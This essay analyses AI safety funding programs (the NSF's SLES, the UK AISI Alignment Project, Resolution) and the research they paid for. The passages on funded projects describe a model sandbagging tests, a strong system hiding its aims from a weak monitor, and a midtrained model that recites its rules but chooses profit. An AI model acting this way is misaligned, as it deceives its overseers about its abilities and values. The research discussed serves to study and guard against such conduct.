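Half of these 12 projects study how training and data shape a model: the two physics projects, Arcadia Impact's, Van Roy's, Duchi's and Kong's. The three in economics and game theory are about incentives, two others are about testing, and LawZero is designing a new kind of system. None of the 12 is mainly about a robot, a vehicle or a power grid.

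The 12 are the ones that a funder, a university or a paper made public, so they are not a random sample. The AI Security Institute said the full list also includes cognitive science, which none of the 12 covers.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

A language model learns from text by people who may be lying, joking or writing fiction. If many stories describe a computer that resists being switched off, the model may learn to produce similar sentences and perhaps to act on them. LawZero wants its system to learn that somebody wrote such a story, without treating the story as fact or as an example to follow.

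Part of the system tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. A medical claim from a clinical trial would count for more than the same claim in an advertisement. This should help the system separate fact from opinion, though a trustworthy source can still be wrong.

The components that propose and check hypotheses communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little "agency" as possible, meaning it should not pursue goals of its own. A checker with goals might approve a false hypothesis because doing so would advance those goals.

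The project's weak point is its assumption that people can understand the messages between the two components. If the components are trained together, ordinary words in those messages might take on unusual meanings, and a person reading them would miss part of the content. The project will need to test whether people understand the messages as well as whether the answers are accurate.

### Bergemann and Morris on incentives

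Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) acknowledge an Alignment Project grant in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which applies mechanism design to AI systems whose aims and abilities are unknown. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information and their own interests. In an auction, for example, the seller doesn't know what each bidder would pay but can choose rules that make honest bidding worthwhile.

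Most of their examples use a simple model. The right action is a number *θ*, and the AI system chooses an action *a*. The person's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)², so large mistakes lower it much more than small ones. The AI system's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Suppose a shop needs 100 boxes and its ordering system has a bias of 10. The system's payoff is highest when it orders 110, which gives the system 0 and the owner −100. The owner doesn't know the bias but can limit the size of the system's orders.

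The owner might test the system before setting the limit. A capable system can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but no system can pass a test that is beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues show that the value of the test depends on how ability and bias are related.

If more capable systems are less biased, the owner can give more freedom to systems that pass the test. A capable system then has no reason to fail, because failing would bring tighter limits. The owner does as well as if they had known the system's ability and bias from the start.

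If more capable systems are more biased, the owner would want to put tighter limits on systems that pass the test. But a capable system could then fail deliberately to get the looser limits meant for weak ones. The owner can do no better than setting the same limits for every system, so the test is useless.

This matters because AI companies already use test results to decide how widely to release a model. The theory can't show which case applies to real models, and some models may fit neither, but it gives experimenters a clear question to investigate.

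In another example, a weak AI monitor oversees a strong system, and both may be biased. The designer offers the monitor a menu of ways to reward the strong system. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu where the option that is best for the monitor always leads the strong system to do what the designer wants, even if nobody knows the monitor's bias.

However, the result holds only if the monitor knows the strong system's bias, perhaps from reading its written reasoning, so it doesn't apply if the system can hide its aims there. The model also assumes that an AI system's choices are consistent enough to describe as preferences. The economists call their examples deliberately stylized and hope they will lead to more serious empirical work.

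The grant also covers "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers. For instance, a developer could erase a system's memory after each test so that it can't learn to recognize the next one. Employers can't do this to human employees, so little of ordinary economics applies to it.

### Silverstein and Ganguli on training

Developers train a model with an optimizer, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The process is like a ball rolling over a hilly landscape where height represents error. With a typical optimizer, the ball settles in a low valley, but there are many such valleys, and it is hard to predict which one it will reach.

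Two models from different valleys of the loss landscape may do equally well in training but behave differently afterward. For example, a chatbot rewarded for answers people like could learn to find out what is true and explain it well, or it could learn to agree with everyone, which is simpler and may earn nearly the same reward.

Silverstein and Ganguli are studying a method called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. In this method, the imaginary ball keeps its energy instead of losing it to friction. Its movement follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can estimate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. They may then be able to change the settings to favor some solutions over others.

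The Stanford team will test the method on larger models and try to steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simple, misaligned ones. Researchers would still need a reliable way to recognize an aligned model, because the probability that training reaches a particular solution doesn't show whether that solution is aligned.

The team will also check whether a change to part of the transformer, the design behind most language models, makes training faster and improves performance. AI companies would want those gains even if the change did nothing for safety. Unlike SLES, the Alignment Project had no rule against safety gains that come mainly from better general performance, so the wider benefits were less of an obstacle to funding.

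### A test of midtraining

The Alignment Project has also helped pay for a study that casts doubt on alignment midtraining, a prominent alignment method. Developers using this method give a partly trained model many documents about how it should behave before they train it on examples of good answers. They hope the model will apply the principles in the documents to situations the examples don't cover.

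In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases in which profit and the charter called for different ships.

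At first, midtraining worked well. The model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and the one that had read about profit chose profit in 92%. The researchers then repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor the opposite motive.

| Midtraining | Follows its midtrained motive, no conflicting examples | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
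| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The midtraining documents contained 190 million tokens (words or parts of words), thousands of times as much text as the conflicting examples. The change was barely noticeable in conversation. The charter model could still state the rules and ranked them above profit when asked, even though it now usually chose profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the problem.

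Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the two charter rules, out of seven, that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. With midtraining, the largest model followed them in 53% of cases, up from 19%. The improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two rules in the documents with general descriptions.

The effect of midtraining was only about a quarter as large when the researchers trained a different model through reinforcement learning instead of examples, without letting it reason first. A version that could reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

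The result comes from one invented setting, and the researchers acknowledge that companies' actual methods may differ from theirs. Midtraining did help when the later examples agreed with it and covered every rule, so they do not conclude that it is useless. Their paper also acknowledges Coefficient Giving, so the credit does not belong to the Alignment Project alone. Still, it is encouraging that a fund with four AI companies among its backers helped pay for a result that is awkward for developers who rely on midtraining.

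### Did SLES fund old work under a new name?

In early 2022, some people in AI safety campaigned for the NSF to fund the subject through another of its programs, and others in the field objected. The critics expected the reviewers to have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem. They also thought the best safety researchers would prefer private funders, who paid faster and already had more money than good applicants to give it to. They expected the NSF's grants to go instead to academics in neighboring fields who could describe their existing work as safety research.

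Supporters replied that NSF grants would make the subject respectable and attract many more capable people, even if some of the money was wasted. One supporter suggested limiting the request to interpretability, which most alignment researchers considered useful and which would be harder to stretch to unrelated work.

The critics were largely right that the money would go to researchers from established neighboring fields, where most SLES investigators came from. They were also right that much of the work would be far from their main concern. Only the two generative AI projects are clearly about the kind of system that worried them, although some of the general methods might apply to it too.

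Calling the work "relabeled" is still unfair. Control engineers were trying to keep machines within safe limits long before SLES, and they already called this safety. The NSF asked for research on the safety of systems that learn, and got it. To show that researchers had only changed the label, critics would have to show that the funded proposals differ little in substance from the same researchers' earlier papers.

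Some of the engineers' ideas may be useful for alignment. Researchers at Princeton are building a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. The Illinois and South Carolina team is designing a system called "Data-enabled Simplex", named after an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more capable but less reliable one. Bergemann and colleagues analyze a similar arrangement, in which a weak monitor either lets a strong AI system act or imposes a safe default. To apply the engineers' work, alignment researchers would have to replace measurements of speed and distance with some way to recognize a harmful action by a language model.

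### Does research with people lose out?

Alignment is partly about people, who give AI systems instructions, judge their answers and decide when to trust them. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that studies of people are valuable, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value them less. The main obstacles to such studies were time, funding and access to participants.

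Bo and colleagues counted only work that collects new data from people, such as through interviews, surveys or experiments. They recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in such work. They studied researchers, not joint funds, but their study suggests that a fund whose first reviewers are mostly technical would support little research with people.

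The 12 known Alignment Project grants fit this prediction, since none of their public descriptions mentions recruiting participants. Duchi's project is about human preferences, and Smolin and Dworczak's is about people's dealings with AI systems, but both could be entirely mathematical.

However, some of the other 48 projects may have collected data from people. If six of the 60 did, a random group of 12 would include none of them about 25% of the time. If 12 did, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Human research is therefore probably a minority of the fund's work, but the evidence is weak because the known projects aren't a random group. The cognitive science projects are the most likely to include human research.

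A shortage of such research would be a practical problem. Bo and colleagues point to explainable AI, where researchers built tools that explain a model's answers and assumed these would help people make better decisions. Experiments later found that explanations can make people trust a model too much. The same could happen with debate between AI systems. A proof that honest systems win debates before an ideal judge is of limited use if tired human judges prefer whichever system sounds more confident.

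### Comparing the grants with the calls

SLES funded a narrower range of work than it invited. Its call named medicine, criminal justice and finance, but none of the 11 project descriptions mentions any of these fields. None mentions interpretability either, though the descriptions are only a sentence or two long and some projects may include it. Interpretability is the part of the call that most resembles Open Philanthropy's published interests, so any influence Open Philanthropy had on the wording doesn't seem to have carried over into the first awards. Interpretability researchers may have had less reason to apply, since they could already seek grants from Open Philanthropy directly.

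The Alignment Project's known grants follow its call more closely. UK AISI asked how well safety rules hold up when an AI system can do things its designers didn't expect, and suggested using "robust mechanism design". It cited a 2005 work by Bergemann and Morris, who then won a grant and wrote a paper on that question. This could mean that AISI attracted the right specialists, or that its detailed list favored people AISI already had in mind.

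Debate was prominent in AISI's own agenda, but none of the 12 descriptions mentions it. LawZero's project, which combines a proposer and a checker, comes closest. The fund may therefore have supported a wider range of ideas than its call suggested, unless the debate projects are among the other 48.

Both programs pooled money, so pooling does not explain the differences between them. SLES's first deadline came six months after ChatGPT's release, while the Alignment Project opened when language models were already central to AI research. The NSF also restricted applicants to American institutions and required a validation plan, which suited engineers, whereas AISI accepted applications from any country and welcomed pure theory. Each of these differences could have shifted the grants from robots toward language models, even if the funders had been the same.

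A more informative comparison would be between the SLES awards and other NSF grants for robotics and formal methods from the same years that had no outside donor. If the same professors did much the same work in both groups, the partnership probably changed the research little. In Britain, the winners of AISI's own Challenge Fund could serve as a comparison for the Alignment Project.

The Alignment Project's four Canadian projects had their own funding. Two use statistics, one uses game theory and one uses physics, and all three fields also appear among the other eight known projects. There is no sign that the separate funding led to different subjects, but four projects is a very small sample, and their leaders had all answered the same call.

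## Would the research have been paid for anyway?

A joint fund can pay for excellent research and still add little, if somebody else would have paid for the same work. Its additionality depends on three questions:

- Did the contribution raise total spending on AI safety?
- Did it move public money away from other science?
- Did it change what researchers did?

Recorded spending on safety can rise without much change in the research. Suppose a gift persuades an agency to spend $20 million on safety, and the money goes to engineers who carry on with work they had already planned. A much smaller program that persuades ten economists to try alignment research might change the research more.

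### Working out the SLES gift

The effect of Open Philanthropy's $5 million depends on which of three things the NSF would have done without it. Assigning a probability to each gives an expected effect. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative.

| NSF spending on the topic without the gift | Chance | Safety research added | Effect on other science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $20 million | Loses $15 million |
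| $15 million | 30% | $5 million | None |
| $20 million | 20% | Nothing | Gains $5 million |

The expected addition is the average of the three amounts, weighted by their chances:

0.5 × $20 million + 0.3 × $5 million + 0.2 × $0 = $11.5 million.

The expected $11.5 million is $2.30 of safety research for every dollar given. It is an average over many similar gifts, and the actual gift may have added nothing or $20 million.

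With the same weights, the expected loss to other science is $6.5 million (half of $15 million, minus a fifth of $5 million). So more than half of the expected gain for safety comes from money that the NSF would otherwise have spent on subjects such as databases or computer networks. Someone who thinks those subjects are as valuable as safety research would count a gain of only $5 million in each of the three cases.

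Even the $5 million may not have been new to the field, since Open Philanthropy might well have spent it on other AI safety grants. In that case, the partnership's expected advantage is $6.5 million ($11.5 million minus $5 million).

### When direct grants would do better

A donor also cares whether the research is relevant to the problem it wants to solve. Suppose Open Philanthropy could have spent the $5 million on direct grants, all of them relevant. The joint program does better only if more than $5 million of the expected $11.5 million, or about 43%, funds equally relevant research.

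Only two of the first 11 SLES projects were clearly about generative AI. If only those two are relevant, the share is 18% and the expected gain is about $2.1 million, so direct grants would have been better. This holds even if the NSF would certainly have spent nothing without the gift, because 18% of $20 million is only $3.6 million.

But a donor might also count the four projects on reinforcement learning and on systems in unfamiliar conditions, whose methods could apply to many kinds of AI. That raises the share to 55% and the expected gain to about $6.3 million, which makes the partnership slightly better. These figures are based on equal budgets for all 11 projects, since the NSF's announcement doesn't list them separately.

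Direct grants can also replace money from other donors. If those donors would have paid for a fifth of the projects anyway, Open Philanthropy's direct grants would have added only $4 million, and the joint program would need a relevant share of just 35% to do better.

The chances matter at least as much as the relevance. The next table keeps the same three possibilities but changes how likely they are.

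| Chance that the NSF alone would spend nothing / $15 million / $20 million | Expected addition | Per dollar given | Relevant share needed to beat direct grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | $16.75 million | $3.35 | 30% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | $11.5 million | $2.30 | 43% |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | $7.5 million | $1.50 | 67% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | $3.5 million | $0.70 | Direct grants always win |

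The expected result depends almost entirely on the chance that there would have been no program. Each ten percentage points of probability moved from "$20 million anyway" to "nothing" adds $2 million to it. A donor who is unsure whether that chance is 30% or 80% can't tell whether the gift was a bargain or only slightly better than an ordinary grant.

### What would the NSF have done?

The most direct evidence is that the program's advocates called Open Philanthropy's support "essential". They knew about the year of negotiation, so they were better informed than most outsiders. If they were right, the NSF would not have run such a program alone, and the gift added about $20 million.

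There are reasons to discount the statement. People who want more programs like SLES benefit if donors believe their money was decisive. The advocates may also have relied on what NSF officials told them, and officials hoping for a gift have little reason to admit that the agency would go ahead without one. "Essential" could also refer to something other than the money, such as Open Philanthropy's interest, which may have helped NSF officials convince their colleagues that the subject was respectable. In that case, a smaller gift might have worked just as well.

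The NSF's share of the budget, however, suggests that it might have funded the research anyway. It planned to spend $3 for every $1 from Open Philanthropy, whereas in the earlier program on fairness it had spent $1 for every $1 from Amazon. An agency that pays three quarters of the cost probably wants the research for its own reasons. The NSF also spent slightly more on the first awards than it had planned, although it had made the whole sum "subject to availability of funds" and could easily have spent less.

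On the other hand, the NSF did not continue SLES with its own money after the two planned years. It may have stopped because the program needed a partner, or for other reasons.

The NSF could also have supported some of the same people without SLES. Many of the winners worked in control theory and formal methods, fields that the NSF funds in other ways. A Princeton team with a good idea for supervising robots might have won an ordinary robotics grant. So even if the program would not have existed without the gift, some of its projects might have been funded anyway.

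A 50% chance that there would have been no program without the gift seems reasonable, but the evidence is too weak to rule out 30% or 70%. The best evidence would be the NSF's internal plans from before the talks began. If a draft budget from 2021 included $15 million for the safety of learning systems, the gift added much less than its supporters think.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

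A program can bring new money to a subject without persuading anyone to change what they study. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, holds open competitions in which scientists choose their own topics. It also issues calls for proposals with money set aside for particular topics, partly to fill gaps in what it supports. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

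Myers compared the text of each call with the scientists' earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare terms that appear in both. Myers then estimated how this similarity and the amount of money on offer affected each scientist's decision to apply, allowing for the number of competitors the scientist could expect. The data included about 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in about one pair out of 1,800.

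Myers's main result is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes about four times as much expected funding. One standard deviation is a surprisingly small move. In one example, a team has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be very close to that work. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away.

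An early version of the paper estimated that such a move costs an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). If the extra million quadruples the total, the original amount was about $330,000 a year.

Money affected scientists' decisions to apply for funding much less than how similar their work was to the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Most people who answer a call are therefore likely to be doing similar work already.

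The largest SLES awards were worth $375,000 a year if they lasted the full four years, far less than an extra $1 million. On Myers's figures, a program like that would mostly attract people whose work was already close to the call, and SLES did. The NSF may have increased the amount of research on the safety of learning systems, but it probably didn't draw many researchers from other subjects into safety work.

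The Alignment Project fits this pattern less well. Its average grant was about $600,000 in total, yet it attracted economists and physicists who seem to have made a much bigger change of topic than a researcher who moves from one monkey vaccine to another. One likely reason is that theorists need less money to change topic. A piece of equipment in a medical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, while an economist who starts to study AI systems mainly needs time to read.

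AISI also wrote separate questions for each field, so that applicants could stay closer to their existing research. An economist who has spent 20 years on mechanism design can answer a question about mechanism design for AI without changing methods. By Myers's measure, such a call would be quite similar to the economist's earlier work, though its purpose is new. If this is right, a well-written call can partly replace a larger grant.

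AISI's list of questions may matter more than the grant. Bergemann and Morris could probably have written their paper on alignment without funding once somebody had shown them the problem. In that case, the list changed their research, and the backers' money mostly gave them more time for it.

Moving scientists to a new topic can be worth the price. The 2018 version of Myers's paper found that targeted and open grants had similar costs and benefits. The published version was more positive about targeted grants because more productive scientists seemed to pursue them, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

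The change may not last, though. In its account of the 2018 version, the American Council on Science and Health says that many researchers returned to their main interests when the targeted grant ended. SLES's first three-year grants are now ending, which offers a chance to check this. If the winners' next proposals are also about safety, the program had a larger effect than its budget suggests. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* says that flexible grants may help researchers pursue promising new directions, but SLES applicants had to commit to a detailed safety plan in advance.

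### Matching money and displaced research

Other economists have studied what happens when one government adds money to another's awards. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research program gives small companies a first award to test an idea, then lets them compete for a larger second one. Some states automatically add money to the first award, so they can't pick just the companies that would have done well anyway.

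*Approximating Exogenous Variation in R&D* (Lanahan and Feldman, 2018) compared companies in Kentucky and North Carolina, which both had such a match, with companies across the border in states that didn't. A company in southern Virginia and one in northern North Carolina might have similar federal awards and local economies, but only the North Carolina company would get the extra money.

The data covered 2002 to 2010, which included a recession. Second awards held steady in the two states with a match but fell in neighboring states. The match helped science and health companies more than others, and companies with less previous success in the program more than regular winners. The National Academies likewise treat automatic state matches as a source of nearly random differences in funding, which researchers can use to measure its effects.

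SSTI, a nonprofit that follows state technology policy, analyzed North Carolina's matching program and reports that a match 10% larger relative to the federal award was associated with about a 5.7% higher chance of a second award.

The most useful of these findings for alignment is that the extra money did more for companies with a weaker record of winning funding. A well-known professor with three other grants will probably manage without a fourth, while the same sum could decide whether a newcomer does the project at all. But AISI's capacity test favored applicants with a track record, so the fund may have found it easier to support good teams than teams that needed the money.

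The state programs also show how a match can move research from one place to another. If a match helps a company in North Carolina win a federal award that a company in Virginia would otherwise have won, North Carolina's figures improve but the country has no more research than before.

Daniel Wilson found this kind of displacement in a study of state tax credits for research, which is quoted in NBER conference material. Companies did about 2.5% more research in a state when that state made it 1% cheaper, and about 2.5% less when other states did the same. The two effects cancel out, so the credits appeared to move research around the country without increasing the total. This is competition between places rather than one funder's money replacing another's, but the result is similar, because every state can show that its policy worked even though the policies together may achieve nothing.

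Alignment funds could raise spending and start new projects without increasing the number of people working on alignment. For example, a university in Germany might use a grant to hire a researcher who would otherwise have studied alignment at a nonprofit in London. This risk is greatest when funding grows faster than the number of qualified people, and it is smaller when a fund attracts specialists from other fields.

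However, other funders rarely replace lost research money in full. In a study by Babina and colleagues, for example, researchers who lost federal money replaced only part of it with private funding. A similar result for alignment would mean that a joint fund clearly increases total research funding, but by less than its full budget.

### The £12 million that came late

The Alignment Project announced its extra £12 million about five months after applications closed. AISI has not said when each new backer joined, but at least OpenAI's share came after the reviews. This money couldn't have attracted new applicants or changed what they proposed.

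The extra money could only increase the number of winners, by about 27 at the average grant size. This is unusually clear evidence for one part of additionality, because the proposals had already been written and reviewed and lacked only money.

That doesn't show what would have happened to those 27 teams without the Alignment Project, or what the donors would have done with the £12 million. Some of the teams might have found another funder, or AISI might have found another backer.

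A donor that already specializes in AI safety probably adds less to total spending than one that doesn't. Schmidt Sciences, which joined at the launch, had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its own AI safety program. If its contribution to the Alignment Project came out of the same budget, another safety project probably went unfunded. The same may be true of money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which joined later, because that fund exists to support this kind of work.

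OpenAI's £5.6 million is harder to judge. The company might have spent it on its own alignment team, on other outside research or on something unrelated to safety. If half of the £12 million would have gone to AI safety anyway, the late money added £6 million to the field, enough for about 13 average projects, even though the fund could support 27 more.

Some of the winners had other supporters. Schmidt Sciences had funded Yoshua Bengio's safety research before LawZero won its grant, and Arcadia Impact's paper on midtraining also credits Coefficient Giving. Teams like these would probably have continued in some form without the grants, perhaps more slowly or on a smaller scale, so the grants probably had a smaller effect than a count of funded projects suggests.

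### What the 41 unfunded finalists could reveal

The best available comparison group is the 41 applicants the AI Security Institute shortlisted but did not fund. That number may now be slightly lower, because the institute has since said the awards went to "over 60 projects".

These 41 teams resemble the winners in important ways. They wanted to do alignment research, passed the same first review and worked with a research sponsor on a full proposal. If AISI asked them today what happened next, more than a year after the decisions were due, it could find out how many:

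- found the money elsewhere, and from whom
- did the project anyway, but later or on a smaller scale
- did different research on alignment
- left the subject

If 20 of the 41 found other money and completed much the same project, that would suggest about half of the weaker winners would have managed without the fund too. If only four did, most of the fund's research probably wouldn't have happened without it, at least among projects near the cutoff.

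The panel presumably rejected some proposals because they were worse than the ones it funded. A rejected team might fail to find money elsewhere for the same reason. This would make the fund look more important than it was, because the winners' better proposals would have had a better chance of getting other funding. AISI could reduce the problem by comparing the lowest-scoring funded proposals with the highest-scoring rejected ones.

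The separate pots of money could help even more. At the NIH, reviewers assess applications by scientific subject, but the money is divided by disease. One of two equally good applications may win only because it went to an institute with more money left. Myers used these groupings to compare winning and losing applications. If a start-up lost in the Alignment Project because the backers that accept companies had run out of money, what happened to it afterwards would be similarly informative, since the loss had nothing to do with the quality of its proposal.

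The Alignment Project may have helped some rejected teams find money elsewhere. Its backers could read and score applications, so one of them might have paid for a rejected project separately. An outside donor might also have been impressed that a team reached the shortlist. In either case, a simple survey would record the project as one that didn't need the fund.

AISI also can't measure what the coaching achieved by comparing winning and losing finalists, because both groups received it. It would have to compare the finalists with the 700 or so applicants rejected earlier, who differ much more from the winners than the losing finalists do.

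The two groups are also small, at 60 and 41 teams. If 80% of the winners and 50% of the losers completed their projects, the margin of error on that gap of 30 percentage points would be about 18 points either way. The comparison could detect a large effect but would probably miss a gap of 10 points.

AISI has the names and scores needed for such a comparison, but does not appear to have published one. The survey would cost very little next to £27 million. It would also be easier to interpret than most, because AISI has not held a second round in which rejected applicants could have reapplied.

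### Can applicants say what would have happened?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells applicants to its own Challenge Fund to propose "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project had a milder rule, under which AISI asked applicants to justify why their organization needed the fund's help and to declare any money from other sources.

Declared co-funding is useful because a funder can check it. If another foundation has already promised to pay half of a project, a new grant can add at most the other half or an earlier start. An applicant's statement that the work depends on the grant is much weaker evidence, because every applicant has a reason to make it, including those who may still get money from other funders.

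People may also misjudge their own prospects even when they are trying to be honest. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals*, McKenzie surveyed participants in a large business plan competition with prizes averaging $50,000. Winners estimated how their companies would have done without the prize, and losers estimated how theirs would have done with it. McKenzie could check the answers because the competition had chosen some winners at random.

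The losers were fairly accurate about how much the prize would have improved their chances of running a business at all. But they greatly overestimated how much larger it would have made their companies, and the winners also overestimated the prize's benefits. This evidence comes from business owners, but researchers may find it just as easy to credit a grant with work they would have done anyway.

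A yes-or-no question also leaves out most of the possible answers. Without a grant, the computer scientist with the code-checking tool might still build it, but a year later and with one student instead of two researchers. She could truthfully say that the project as proposed wouldn't happen without the grant, even though the fund's contribution would be a faster and better version of it.

If AISI applied the rule strictly, it could also reward the wrong teams. A weak team that nobody else wants to support could honestly say that its research wouldn't happen without the grant, while a strong team with several interested funders would have to admit that its research might go ahead anyway. The best candidates for a grant are good projects with few other sources of funding, and a funder can identify those only by judging quality and need separately.

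AISI would do better to ask applicants for the percentage chance that their project will start within a year if the application fails, and which other funders they have approached. It could keep the answers from the people who choose the winners, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. It could then compare the rejected teams' answers with what those teams did. If teams that gave themselves a 20% chance of starting went ahead half the time, AISI would know how far to adjust the winners' answers.

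## Do joint funds last beyond a first round?

Neither SLES nor the Alignment Project is accepting applications. The NSF took applications for SLES at two planned deadlines and has since archived the program. In 2025 the AI Security Institute gave Alignment Project applicants the dates for "round 1", which suggests it planned more rounds from the start, but there has been no round 2.

When the UK government announced the first winners in February 2026, it said the second round was "due to open this summer". In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still gave summer as the expected date on its website. By August, AISI had changed the notice to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants. AISI does not appear to have published a later notice or a reason for the change.

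The wording allows for a round in 2027, but a team that narrowly missed out in the first round and spent the spring improving its proposal had no competition to enter.

Joint funds have a better record with rounds that the partners budgeted for in advance. The NSF and Open Philanthropy settled the money for both SLES deadlines before the first one. The NSF and Amazon planned three years of their fairness program at the outset, and the NSF was still selecting projects in 2022. The Alignment Project gave a season for its second round but published no budget. If AISI has awarded the whole £27 million, as its website states, another round would need new money. AISI could have saved the £12 million that arrived late for a second round. It seems to have funded about 27 more projects in the first round instead, which was good for those teams but left little to guarantee another round.

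### The departures from AISI

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in May 2026 that the institute would need someone to succeed him. In June, he and two members of AISI's alignment team founded a nonprofit with four people from Timaeus, a group that studies alignment using a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. They named it Sequent and renamed it Resolution two weeks later.

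More researchers from the alignment team were to follow. According to Resolution, that team ran the Alignment Project, so AISI was losing some of the people who knew the fund best just as the second round was due to open.

There is no public evidence that the departures caused the missing round, although the two happened around the same time. AISI changed its plans between March and August, and could have done so before or after Irving decided to leave. Some researchers might have left partly because they knew that no second round was coming. Other explanations for the missing round are just as possible. The remaining staff may have been busy with 60 projects, some backers may have declined to pay again, or AISI may have thought that private donors were now covering the field.

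A general shortage of money looks less likely. In October, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). But that was too late to save a summer round, and the Treasury described the money as support for testing, research and technical standards, not alignment grants.

The same package included a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is 40 times the face value of AWS's offer to the Alignment Project. AI companies are evidently still willing to contribute to public research in Britain, at least on subjects other than alignment.

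### One large grant or 60 smaller ones

Resolution soon had far more money than the fund its founders had helped to run. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Size | £27 million (about $36 million) | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
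| Recipients | About 60 projects in eight countries | One nonprofit, with its main office in Berkeley |
| Planned or actual time to a decision | Eight to ten weeks after the deadline | Six weeks after the first conversation |
| Funders | 16 named backers | Coefficient Giving |
| Length of support | Six to 24 months recommended | Not published |

Six weeks is very fast for such a large sum. But AISI had more than 800 applications to review, many from people it had probably never heard of, while Coefficient Giving was assessing one organization with a well-known leader.

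Large grants also save assessors' time. At the Alignment Project's average grant of about $600,000, $160 million would pay for about 265 projects. To spend that much, AISI would have had to fund a third of its applicants instead of one in 13, and the extra projects would probably have been weaker.

This matters more as the field gets more money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Staff time is the main limit on its work. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, similarly warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that a shortage of grantmakers could delay the use of new money by years. When there is plenty of money but few people to assess applications, one grant of $160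 million is much easier to make than 265 small ones.

Resolution chooses between ideas internally. A handful of research directors, who report to Irving, will have considerable freedom to choose their projects and staff. An outsider with a good idea has to persuade one of them or get a share of Resolution's small budget for outside grants.

Resolution's founders see an advantage in bringing different specialists together. For example, game theorists might prove that honest answers win a debate between two AI systems when both play as well as they can. That is of little use if ordinary training never gets the systems to play that well, which is a question for learning theorists. The founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. If the two groups work in different places and talk every six months, they will talk only six times in three years, while in one building they could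 talk that often in a week.

People who talk every day may also come to share mistakes. Resolution hopes to avoid this by giving each research area its own leadership and culture, and there is already some open disagreement. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, researchers who had just joined wrote that their move was not "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything else the organization does.

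The 60 small grants are spread more widely, but they aren't completely independent of Resolution. AISI's alignment team, where some of Resolution's founders worked, wrote the agenda behind the fund's questions, so both programs could suffer if the team was wrong about which problems matter. A physicist with an Alignment Project grant can still follow a surprising result without fitting it into a larger organization's plans.

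Relying on one funder is riskier than relying on several. If Coefficient Giving later lost interest, Resolution would have to replace all of its funding at once, while losing one backer of the Alignment Project would affect only some of the projects. Resolution could also receive up to a third less than the headline sum if it struggles to hire. It hopes to find other funders after it has shown some success.

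An organization can also raise money from several funders itself. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Having several donors gives FAR.AI a better chance of surviving the loss of one, and the donors don't need to agree on a joint call.

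### What happens to people on short grants

A six-month project that began in March 2026 ended in September, when there was no second round to apply to. The professor in charge usually still has a job, but the people hired for the project may not.

Suppose the computer scientist with the code-checking tool hired a postdoctoral researcher for one year, starting in May 2026. The researcher would need a new position by May 2027 and would probably start looking this winter. With no further grant expected, the researcher would find it hard to refuse an offer from a software company. The tool might then go unfinished because the researcher had built its training data.

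Other grants from the AI Security Institute (AISI) could help some teams. In May 2026 AISI was still advertising its Challenge Fund, but the maximum grant of £200,000 is less than half the Alignment Project's average. AISI had already closed its first program, the Systemic Safety Grants, after choosing 20 projects. It seems more willing to start new programs than to repeat old ones, so a team that wants to continue may have to rewrite its plans to fit each new call.

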